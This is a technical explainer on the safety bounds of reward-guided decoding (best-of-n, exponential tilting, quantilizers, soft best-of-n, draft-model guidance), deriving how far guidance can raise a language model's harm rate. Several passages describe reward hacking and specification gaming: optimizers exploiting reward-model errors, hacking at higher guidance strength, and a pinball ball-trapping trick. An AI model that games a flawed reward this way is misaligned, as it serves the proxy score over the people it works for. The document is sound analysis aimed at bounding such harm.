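# Safety bounds on reward-guided decoding: how far a reward can move a language model from its base behavior

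## Reward-guided decoding and what staying within a base model's safety behavior means

Reward-guided decoding is a group of methods for steering a language model's answers while the model runs, without changing the model itself. A separate program, the reward model, rates answers or parts of answers, and the decoding procedure uses these ratings to choose among the language model's outputs or to make some more likely. Developers use these methods to get answers that are more helpful, more often correct or less harmful. But the reward model is learned and imperfect, so guidance can also push a system toward harmful answers that the original model would almost never give.

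The *base model* is the language model being guided, and its weights stay frozen. For a fixed prompt, π0(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer y. Guidance produces a different distribution over answers, the *guided policy* π.

### How a base model answers, and how often it answers badly

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The decoder draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities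 of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different answers, so safety on a prompt depends on how often the answers are harmful. Let B be the *harm set*, all answers to the prompt that count as harmful under some fixed standard. The *base harm rate* ε is the probability that the base model's answer falls in B. The running example is a prompt on which the base model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples on average, so ε = 0.0001. In a million calls with this prompt, the base model would produce about 100 harmful answers. A tester who drew 10,000 independent samples would still have a 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, chance of seeing no harmful answer.

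Rates of this size are realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling produces unsafe outputs from models that seem safe, because on many queries the chance of a harmful output is low but not zero. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 production turns with the model GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. That figure is an average over a mix of conversations, so the rate on any one prompt may be far higher or lower.

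### Reward models, and why developers leave the weights alone

Developers typically build a reward model by collecting pairs of answers, asking people which they prefer, and training a network to give the preferred answer the higher score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The trained network is a function r(y) that assigns a single number to an answer y. Its *range* R is the highest score minus the lowest.

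The score stands in for what people want and does not always match it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that the people who supply the comparisons often disagree, with agreement rates of only 68% and 72% in two well-known datasets. Reward models also have blind spots that an optimizer can exploit. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) assumes that no deployed system has the true reward.

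The older way to use a reward model is to retrain the language model against it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with add-ons that act only at inference time, while the model is answering. Developers cannot easily change the reward after retraining, but with an add-on they can swap it or change its weight from one request to the next. An add-on also works when the model's weights are frozen or out of reach, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes, and one scorer can sometimes serve several base models. However, an add-on requires more computation for every answer than a retrained model does.

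Reward-guided decoding can change a model's behavior as much as training can, even though the model's weights stay frozen. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reward-guided sampling on a model with 7 billion parameters and reached 87.8% on a coding benchmark and 78.4% on a mathematics benchmark, ahead of a standard reinforcement learning method. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) found that guided sampling makes models with only basic pretraining behave more like models with further training.

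### Four families of guidance

The simplest method, *best-of-n*, draws n complete answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives its exact output distribution. If no two answers tie on reward, the probability of returning answer y is the chance that all n draws score at or below y, minus the chance that all n score strictly below it. In the paper's smallest example, two answers are equally likely and have rewards 0 and 1. The low-reward answer is returned only if every draw produces it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. At n = 5 that is about 3%, down from 50% with a single draw.

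Weighted sampling works on partial answers. The designer defines a target distribution by multiplying each answer's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and then tries to sample from it. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use Sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of unfinished answers. The sampler extends each answer with the base model, weights it by its reward factor, and now and then redraws the population, copying candidates with high weights and dropping those with low weights. They criticize best-of-n for applying the reward only after the candidates have been generated, which leaves the base model's probabilities to determine most of the generation.

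Token-by-token guidance adds a multiple of a reward-based score to the logit of each candidate token at every step, then samples as usual. Most rewards apply only to finished text, so the score has to be a forecast of the final reward. A natural choice is the *value function*, the expected final reward if the base model completes the answer from that point. Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, trains a network to predict this value.

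Search methods generate several continuations, score them, and continue from the better ones. *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) does this over a tree of partial answers, using a learned value function and a fixed language model. Searching for reward alone doesn't keep the output close to the base model's ordinary text. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, based on the KL divergence from the base model, and look for the policy that maximizes the result. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) solves such a penalized problem at inference time, updating the policy one token at a time.

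### The KL-penalized objective and exponential tilting

The KL divergence of the guided policy from the base model is the average, over guided outputs, of the log of how much likelier each output is than under the base model:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalized objective is to choose π so as to maximize

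(average of r(y) under π) − β · KL(π‖π0)

where β > 0 sets the price of departure. There are two separate reasons for paying it. One is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The other holds even for a perfect reward: Korbak and colleagues show that pure reward maximization puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, and so destroys the variety of the original model.

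The maximization has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing answers at decoding time, sets out the calculation. Introduce a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0

Rearranged, the log of the ratio π(y)/π0(y) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating both sides and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one gives

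π(y) = π0(y) · e^(λ r(y)) / Z, with λ = 1/β and Z = Σ π0(y) · e^(λ r(y))

The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The operation, called *exponential tilting*, multiplies each answer's base probability by e raised to λ times its reward, then renormalizes. The multiplier λ is the *guidance strength*. At λ = 0 the guided policy is the base model, and as λ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

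Tilting multiplies the odds of answer y against answer y′ by e^(λ(r(y) − r(y′))). The normalizing constant Z cancels, so only differences in reward matter. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, while doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A guidance strength λ reported without the range of the reward therefore gives almost no information about how far the policy can move.

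In the running example, suppose that the reward model wrongly scores every harmful answer one point above every harmless one, that scores are equal within each group, and that λ = 2. The guided harm rate is

0.0001 · e² / (0.9999 + 0.0001 · e²) ≈ 0.00074

or about 7.4 in 10,000. If the reward model has the order right and scores harmful answers one point lower, the same formula gives about 1 in 74,000. The procedure and the strength are the same in both cases, and only the sign of the reward difference has changed.

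### Four meanings of staying within the envelope

The *safety envelope* is the range of harm rates that one is prepared to regard as no worse than the base model's, or worse only by a bounded amount. This can mean at least four things:

- No new outputs: if π0(y) = 0, then π(y) = 0. Anything the base model never says stays unsaid.
- A multiplicative limit: π(B) ≤ M · ε, for a stated factor M.
- An additive limit: π(B) ≤ ε + δ, for a stated increment δ.
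- An absolute ceiling: π(B) ≤ τ, for a stated rate τ, whatever the base model does.

The last three are easy to confuse on the running prompt because, with M = 10, δ = 0.001 and τ = 0.001, they allow nearly the same harm rate. The rates they allow differ more on prompts where the base model is much safer or much less safe.

| Base harm rate ε | Allowed by M = 10 | Allowed by δ = 0.001 | Allowed by τ = 0.001 |
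|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (running example) | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 5.1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

On the safest prompt, the additive limit would let harm become 100,000 times as frequent. That may be tolerable for rude language, but it is plainly not tolerable for instructions that could kill many people. On the least safe prompt, the multiplicative limit permits harm in half of all answers. The base model itself exceeds the ceiling on that prompt, so a guided system can meet the ceiling only by being safer than the base model.

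An additive limit is convenient for anyone planning around a number of incidents, because δ = 0.001 adds at most 1,000 expected harmful answers over a million calls. A multiplicative limit protects best where the base rate is already tiny. The ceiling is probably closest to what a regulator or a customer wants, but a comparison with the base model can establish it only if ε is also known. Some training methods impose a ceiling directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as maximizing helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, which a separate cost model measures.

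### Why "no new outputs" excludes so little

A promise that a guided model will never produce an answer its base model could not produce rules out almost nothing for a standard language model. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) explains that the softmax function gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. For example, a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.001 has probability 10^−600, so it counts as something the base model could produce even though no one will ever see it do so.

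Little protection remains in the running example, because the base model gives harmful answers with positive probability. A guided policy that returned one of those answers every time would have a harm rate of 100% without introducing any new output.

The condition becomes somewhat more restrictive when the decoder truncates, which means it removes unlikely tokens before each draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, and min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. All of these rules give many answers a probability of exactly zero. Best-of-n and reweighting of truncated samples both preserve those zeros, because they only use answers that the truncated model has produced.

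Truncation removes improbable tokens, not necessarily harmful ones. Suppose the 1-in-10,000 harm arises from four successive choices, each between a 90% token and a 10% token, and occurs only if the 10% token is sampled all four times. Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 keeps both tokens at every choice, so the harm rate does not change. In other cases, truncation can even raise the harm rate, because rescaling makes each surviving token up to 1/p times as likely. At p = 0.95, this compounds to a factor of up to 13 over 50 tokens. Although that is a worst case, it means ε has to be measured with truncation on.

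The order in which the decoder applies truncation and guidance also matters. Suppose the base model gives 96% to a token that begins a refusal and 4% to one that begins a harmful answer, and guidance adds 3 to the harmful token's logit. If the decoder first truncates at p = 0.95, it removes the harmful token, and guidance can't bring it back. If it applies guidance first, the harmful token rises to 46% and survives truncation, so the decoder begins a harmful answer almost half the time, which the truncated base model would never do at this step. Some methods go beyond reweighting. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats dependence on what the base model can sample as a weakness, and inserts tokens chosen with the help of the reward model's gradients.

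### The argument for safety and its four premises

A case that a guided system is safe on the running prompt, made by comparison with its base model, needs four premises:

1. The base model is safe enough on this prompt.
2. The guided policy stays close to the base model.
3. Closeness of that kind limits harm.
4. The running system really samples from the policy that someone analyzed.

If all four hold, the running system's harm rate stays inside the chosen envelope. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and good evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another.

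Judging whether the base model is safe enough requires measurement, and published figures mostly measure something slightly different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model without the surrounding safeguards, as this comparison requires. The test prompts are deliberately hard, though, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The alternative is to replay real conversations with a new model. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts made this way were off by a median factor of 1.5, and the company does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method should therefore be able to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 averaged over traffic. Measuring that rate for a single prompt requires sampling it many thousands of times, and *Forecasting Rare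 Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies the cost of repeated sampling as a practical obstacle.

Designers can use λ and the range of the reward to partly control how close the guided model stays to the base model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found reward hacking after raising the guidance strength from 0.5 to 2.0 in a token-by-token method. The reward went up, but GPT-4, acting as judge, less often rated the answers at least as good as the base model's. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this even at higher strengths.

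However, researchers usually want a policy to stay close to the base model for reasons other than safety. Beirami and colleagues want a small KL divergence because it implies that most of the base model's capabilities are preserved. Mudgal and colleagues limit their experiments to KL divergences below 10 nats because policies beyond that point show significant signs of overfitting. Neither reason implies anything about an event that happens once in 10,000 samples. Whether closeness also limits harm is a separate mathematical question, and the answer depends on the measure of closeness and how small its value is.

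The match between the running system and the analyzed policy gets the least attention of the four. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to sample from the chosen one. The second failure is common. Zhu and Lu prove that a simple guided sampler, which follows a single partial answer with no correction step, cannot get arbitrarily close to its tilted target unless the reward model is perfect. Ordinary software settings can also cause a mismatch. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), the llama.cpp library by default truncates before it applies temperature (a rescaling of the logits that makes sampling more or less random), while the transformers library does the reverse. The same nominal settings can thus define different policies in the two libraries.

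When harms are rare, a sampler has to match its target distribution very closely. The standard measure of sampling error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one set of answers. The harmful answers are one such set, so a distance of 0.01, which would satisfy most users, could by itself add one percentage point to the harm rate. That is 100 times the base rate in the running example. To keep the sampling error from adding more than ε, the distance would have to be 0.0001 or less.

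## Bounds that hold whatever the reward is

A developer usually can't predict how a reward model will score the harmful answers to a particular prompt. Several limits on harm hold anyway. They would hold if the scores were random, or if an adversary had chosen them, because they depend only on how far the decoding procedure can raise an answer's probability. Each rests on a *density-ratio cap*, a number M such that no answer is more than M times as likely under the guided policy as under the base model:

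π(y) ≤ M · π0(y) for every answer y

### Why capping probabilities is the same as capping costs

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on risks from advanced AI, arrived at this cap in 2015 by thinking about costs. Suppose each answer y does some amount of damage c(y), which is zero or more, and the designer does not know the function c. Taylor's requirement is that the guided policy's expected cost be at most M times the base model's, whatever c turns out to be:

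Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ M · Σ π0(y) c(y) for every c ≥ 0

This requirement is equivalent to a density-ratio cap, although it looks much stricter because it covers every possible cost function. If the cap holds, multiplying both sides of π(y) ≤ M · π0(y) by c(y) preserves the inequality because c(y) is never negative, and summing over all answers gives the cost requirement. Conversely, if the requirement holds, let the cost be 1 for any one answer y* and 0 for all others. The two expected costs are then π(y*) and π0(y*), so the requirement reduces to π(y*) ≤ M · π0(y*). Since y* could be any answer, the cap holds for all of them.

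Setting the cost to 1 on the harm set B and 0 elsewhere gives π(B) ≤ Mε, the multiplicative limit on harm.

A harm rate counts a rude remark and working instructions for a weapon equally, whereas the cost requirement weights each harm by its severity. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the harmful answers on the running prompt is catastrophic, so the base model gives a catastrophic answer once in 10 million samples. A policy that only kept its overall harm rate within the limit for M = 10, which is 1 in 1,000, could make every harmful answer catastrophic, a 10,000-fold increase in catastrophes. Capping each answer's probability at 10 times its base value keeps catastrophes at or below 1 in a million. If an ordinary harm costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 10,000, the base model's expected cost is about 0.0011 per answer. The cap holds the guided policy's expected cost to about 0.011, while a policy that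 limited only its harm rate could reach 10.

A policy can exceed the cap on a few answers and still be fairly safe. Let δ be the total probability above the cap, which is the sum of π(y) − M · π0(y) over the answers where this difference is positive. Summing over B gives π(B) ≤ Mε + δ. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) build a variant of best-of-n that penalizes this excess.

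### Quantilizers

The policy that gets the most reward a given cap allows is the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* presents as Taylor's safer alternative to maximizing. It ranks all answers by reward and takes the best ones until their total probability under the base model reaches a fraction q. If the last answer would push the total past q, the quantilizer counts only as much of that answer's probability as fits. It then samples from this set in proportion to the counted probability.

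Answers fully inside the set have probability π0(y)/q, the last one may have less, and the rest have zero, so no answer is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base model. Sampling from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the base model's average harm, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times. The quantilizer is the same as the base model at q = 1 and gets closer to always returning the highest-scoring answer as q shrinks toward zero.

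The optimality proof is an exchange argument. If a policy that respects the cap 1/q gives some answer less probability than the cap allows while giving some to a lower-scoring answer, then moving a little probability from the lower-scoring answer to the higher-scoring one raises the average reward without exceeding the cap. A policy that can't be improved this way must give each answer as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities add up to one. That policy is the quantilizer. By the equivalence above, any policy with a higher average reward than the quantilizer must violate Taylor's requirement for some cost function. "Optimal" here means optimal by the reward model's score, which may be wrong.

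If the reward ranks the harmful answers first on the running prompt, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a harm rate of exactly 1%, and at q = 0.0001 every answer is harmful. If the harmful answers are spread evenly through the ranking, the harm rate stays at 1 in 10,000 for any q.

No computer can rank every possible answer, so a practical quantilizer must work from samples. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, suggest estimating the threshold score that only the top fraction q of base answers reach, then drawing answers until one exceeds it. An error in this estimate changes the cap. If 0.5% of answers pass when the designer intended 1%, the cap is 200 instead of 100.

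Another suggestion there is to draw N answers and return one of the best k, chosen uniformly at random. Each draw then has at most a 1/k chance of being returned. The N draws contain N · π0(y) copies of y on average, so π(y) ≤ (N/k) · π0(y). This cap is exact, and there is no threshold to estimate. For example, drawing 1,000 answers and choosing among the top 100 makes any answer at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base model.

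### Returning one of n base samples

With k = 1 this procedure is best-of-n, and the cap is n. A more direct argument covers any rule that returns one of n independent base samples unaltered, whether the choice comes from a reward model, a human judge or a coin. The rule cannot return a harmful answer unless at least one sample is harmful, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − ε)^n. Hence

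π(B) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The worst possible reward, which ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one, attains the first limit exactly because the decoder then returns a harmful answer whenever it has drawn one. With this reward, the harm rate on the running prompt is 0.995% at n = 100, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

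How close a real reward model comes to this worst case depends on where it ranks the harmful answers. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, rewrite the exact output distribution of best-of-n as a ratio π(y)/π0(y), which is a sum of n terms, none larger than 1. For an individually rare answer, the sum is close to n · F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of base answers that score no higher. At n = 100, an answer at the very top of the ranking becomes 100 times as likely as under the base model, one at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile 0.003 times as likely. Rare answers ranked below about the 95.5th percentile become less likely.

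Best-of-100 therefore raises the harm rate only if some harmful answers score in roughly the top 4.5%. This could easily happen, for example, when a prompt asks for dangerous instructions and the base model nearly always refuses, because a reward model trained to score helpful answers highly may rank the rare compliant answer first.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random, as one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, instead of fixing it in advance. If base rewards are spread evenly over their range, the paper's formula for the output distribution gives a maximum ratio of output to base probability of μ + 1, the average number of samples.

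The same pattern holds even when the decoder checks after each draw whether to stop. By Wald's identity, a standard result about sums with a random number of terms, the average number of harmful draws is ε times the average number of draws. The decoder can't return harmful answers more often than it draws them, so its cap is the average number of draws. A system that resamples until a score passes a fixed threshold might average 3 draws on one prompt and 5,000 on another. Its cap on the second prompt is 5,000, however low the average over all prompts.

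The nε limit also holds if the samples depend on one another, as long as each one taken alone follows π0. It fails if the system merges candidates or asks the model to revise them, because the output is then no longer a base sample.

### Exponential tilting

Under exponential tilting, the ratio π(y)/π0(y) is e^(λ r(y))/Z, where Z is the base model's average of e^(λr). The numerator is at most e^(λ r_max) and Z is at least e^(λ r_min), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. The ratio is therefore at most M = e^(λR), where R = r_max − r_min is the range of the reward.

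The exact worst case is slightly lower. The guided harm rate is a/(a + b), where a is the sum of π0(y) · e^(λ r(y)) over harmful answers and b is the same sum over harmless ones. It is largest when a is as large as possible and b as small as possible, so the worst reward gives every harmful answer the top score and every harmless answer the bottom score. The earlier calculation for a one-point gap at λ = 2 is the case λR = 2 of the general formula:

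π(B) = ε · e^(λR) / (1 − ε + ε · e^(λR))

On the running prompt, this is about 1.5% at λR = 5 and 69% at λR = 10. Because λR appears in an exponent, doubling the guidance strength raises the harm rate from a level that might be acceptable in some applications to one that would not be acceptable in any.

Many reward models output unbounded scores, so there is no cap on how much tilting can raise an answer's probability unless the designer clips the scores. Even with clipping, the bound e^(λR) is often loose. If nearly all harmless answers score in the middle of the range, the probability of a harmful answer at the top rises by a factor of about e^(λR/2), which at λR = 5 is 12 instead of 148. A designer can estimate the normalizing constant Z from scored base samples to get a tighter figure for a given prompt.

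### Soft best-of-n

Exact sampling from the tilted policy is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) introduced an approximation that needs only samples and their scores. The method draws n answers from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λr), where λ is the paper's symbol for the inverse of the guidance strength. At λ = 0 it returns a base sample, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

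The output is still one of n base samples, so the cap n applies. Limited guidance strength lowers it further. A candidate has its best chance of winning when it scores at the top of the range and its n − 1 rivals score at the bottom, and that chance is e^(λR)/(e^(λR) + n − 1). Multiplying by the n places in which the candidate could appear gives

M = n · e^(λR) / (e^(λR) + n − 1)

This cap is never more than n and never more than e^(λR). With n = 100 and λR = 5, it is about 60. Extra samples also stop adding risk after a point. At λR = 2, the cap stays below 7.4 even with 10,000 samples, while best-of-n with that many samples can reach a harm rate of 63%. In an experiment with a weak reward model, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that soft best-of-n reduced the loss of true quality that can occur when best-of-n selects for high scores (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*).

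Verdun and colleagues also bound how quickly soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy. The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the soft best-of-n policy is at most sinh²(λR/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. By this bound, about 3,700 samples are enough to keep the divergence within 0.01 nats at λR = 5, and about 550,000 are enough at λR = 10.

The paper argues that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general, but a small calculation suggests that soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy faster. With two equally likely answers and λ chosen so that tilting triples the odds of the better one, the tilted policy returns the better answer 75% of the time. Soft best-of-n returns it 69.4% of the time with 4 samples and 72.4% with 8. Doubling the samples therefore cuts the KL divergence between the two policies more than fourfold, whereas a 1/n rate would halve it. The upper bound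 is safe to rely on, though it probably greatly overestimates the number of samples needed.

For the running prompt, the caps and the exact worst harm rates compare as follows.

| Method | Cap M | Setting that keeps harm within 1 in 1,000 | Worst harm rate, milder setting | Worst harm rate, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | q ≥ 0.1 | 1% at q = 0.01 | 100% at q = 0.0001 |
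| Best-of-n | n | n ≤ 10 | 0.995% at n = 100 | 63% at n = 10,000 |
| Exponential tilting | e^(λR) | λR ≤ 2.3 | 1.5% at λR = 5 | 69% at λR = 10 |
| Soft best-of-n | n · e^(λR) / (e^(λR) + n − 1) | n ≤ 10 or λR ≤ 2.3 | 0.6% at n = 100, λR = 5 | 47% at n = 10,000, λR = 10 |

### When a smaller model drafts the candidates

Drawing many samples from a large model is slow, so some systems let a small *draft model* write the candidates. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, combine this with soft best-of-n. For each step of a chain of reasoning, the draft model writes n candidates. Each one gets a corrected score,

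r(y) + (1/λ) · log( π0(y) / πS(y) )

where πS is the draft model's distribution. The correction lowers the score of text that is less likely under the base model than under the draft model. The decoder picks a candidate by a softmax draw on λ times the corrected scores and keeps it if its corrected score reaches a threshold u. Otherwise it draws n new candidates from the base model and applies ordinary soft best-of-n.

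Without the threshold, Geuter and colleagues prove that the method comes within δ nats of the tilted policy once n is at least (K · e^(2λ r_max) − 1)/(e^δ − 1), where r_max is the highest reward. K measures the mismatch between the base and draft models. It is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the base model from the draft model, so it equals 1 when the two are identical. They also show that, under mild assumptions, the gap in expected true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

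These results guarantee little at the settings that worked in practice. The experiments used λ = 20, rewards between 0 and 1, and at most 256 candidates. By this formula, coming within 1 nat would take more than 10^17 candidates, even with a perfect draft model.

The cap of n no longer holds when the candidates come from a draft model. The nε argument still works, but ε has to be the draft model's harm rate. Suppose that on the running prompt the draft model produces harmful text once in 100 samples, 100 times as often as the base model, and treat the whole answer as a single step. At λ = 20, the correction for this difference lowers a harmful candidate's score by only 0.23. If the reward model gives harmful text a score of 1 and everything else 0, the harmful candidate ends up at 0.77. It outscores the harmless candidates and passes the threshold of 0.5 that Geuter and colleagues used. With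 n = 16 the harm rate is about 15%, while soft best-of-16 on base samples could not exceed 0.16%.

The threshold does supply a weaker cap. A draft candidate can pass only if πS(y) ≤ π0(y) · e^(λ(r(y) − u)), and the draft model produces it in one of n tries with probability at most n · πS(y). The fallback to base samples adds at most n · π0(y). Together these give

M = n · (1 + e^(λ(r_max − u)))

for each step. At the published settings with n = 16 this is about 350,000, and on the running prompt any cap above 10,000 allows a harm rate of 100%.

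Raising u to the top of the reward range would lower the cap to 2n, but the decoder would then reject more drafts and run more slowly. In the timing experiments it accepted 77% to 92% of draft steps, so most of the text came from the smaller model. The method cut running time by up to 28% on mathematics and science problems, but Geuter and colleagues did not measure harmful output. Anyone who wants both the speed and a safety bound should measure the draft model's harm rate as carefully as the base model's.

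### Where the caps stop helping

All of these caps are multiples of the base model's harm rate, so they are useless when that rate is high. If the base model is harmful 5% of the time, best-of-20 with the worst reward is harmful 64% of the time, and any cap of 20 or more times the base rate permits harm 100% of the time. Avoiding this problem requires knowing something about the reward.

The problem is smaller if the concern is the rate over all traffic, because the inequality π(B) ≤ Mε still holds when both sides are averaged over prompts. For example, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model with that rate would produce at most 86 per 100,000 under a cap of M = 10. But attackers choose prompts on which the base model is weak, and a bound on the average over ordinary traffic does not limit the rate on those prompts.

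A cap also limits good answers. If the base model finds an excellent solution once in a million samples, a cap of 10 keeps its probability at or below 1 in 100,000. Sriraman and Block doubt that the policies worth aiming for stay within any fixed multiple of the base model when rewards are graded and answers are long. Verdun and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which an answer's reward is the average over m independent tokens, each scored between 0 and 1. Beating the base model's average by g then requires at least roughly e^(2mg²) samples. For g = 0.1, this is 55 samples at 200 tokens and nearly 500 million at 1,000 tokens. Real tokens are not independent, but longer answers probably do need more samples, and a value of n small enough to protect the running prompt leaves little room to improve them. Selecting token by token needs far fewer samples, but its caps multiply across tokens.

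In practice, a large n may not be worth using. Schweisthal and colleagues scored 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems for three models. As n grew, the average score of the selected answer kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. They recommend using more than one sample only when a lower confidence bound shows an improvement over the base model. But their "no-harm" guarantee concerns average reward, and a few thousand logged answers would provide almost no information about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

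Taylor's cost function is never negative, which suits a harm rate but not every use of a model. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out. The hidden part may average no worse than −k under the base distribution. Which policy has the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

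- If hidden benefits are limited but hidden losses are not, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. With no hidden benefits at all, it loses at most k/q.
- If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee belongs either to full maximization or to the base distribution itself, and never to a quantilizer in between.
- If neither is limited, only the base distribution has any guarantee.

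The last case arises because large gains and losses can cancel in the base model's average. Suppose 1% of base answers have a hidden value of −1,000, another 1% have +1,000, and the rest have 0. A bad reward model could rank the harmful group in the top tenth and the beneficial group below it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then return a harmful answer 10% of the time and a beneficial one never, for an average hidden value of −100. MIRI lists this weakness among the approach's open problems. The limit π(B) ≤ Mε still holds here, but it is a poor guide to whether people are better off overall.

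Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. A car in a valley earned reward for being farther right instead of for finishing quickly, and a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward. In video pinball, the reward was the game's score, which didn't penalize a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximize the flawed reward. They were clearly better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Only the pinball task met the theorem's conditions.

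These tests are weak evidence about language models. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated quantilization and had no exact cap. Best-of-n, by contrast, samples directly from the base model. The approximation may also partly explain why the quantilizers did poorly against imitation, and three tasks with five training runs each are too few to tell.

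## What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Papers on reward-guided decoding usually report the KL divergence, which is the average log of the density ratio, and seldom report a cap on the ratio itself. If the ratio is at most M everywhere, the KL divergence is at most log M, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small ratio for every answer. A policy with a small KL divergence can still make a few answers thousands of times more likely, and those may be the harmful ones.

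Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n may help risk-management teams preserve safety by guaranteeing that the deployed policy stays near a safe reference. This suggestion is reasonable for common behavior, but the guarantee is very weak for harm that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The formula follows from the density ratio of an individually rare answer, n · F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of base answers that score no higher. The log of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log F. For the winner of n draws, F behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, so log F averages −1/n. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats.

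Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample to the formula being exact is the earlier model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

The formula is too high when the same answer is likely to appear more than once in the n draws. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-100, this keeps the error below 0.01 nats as long as no answer is likelier than about 1 in 2 million. Long answers usually meet this condition, unlike short factual ones. With Gemma 9B and prompts such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees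 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to models with infinitely many possible answers and showed that it is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two answers have the same reward.

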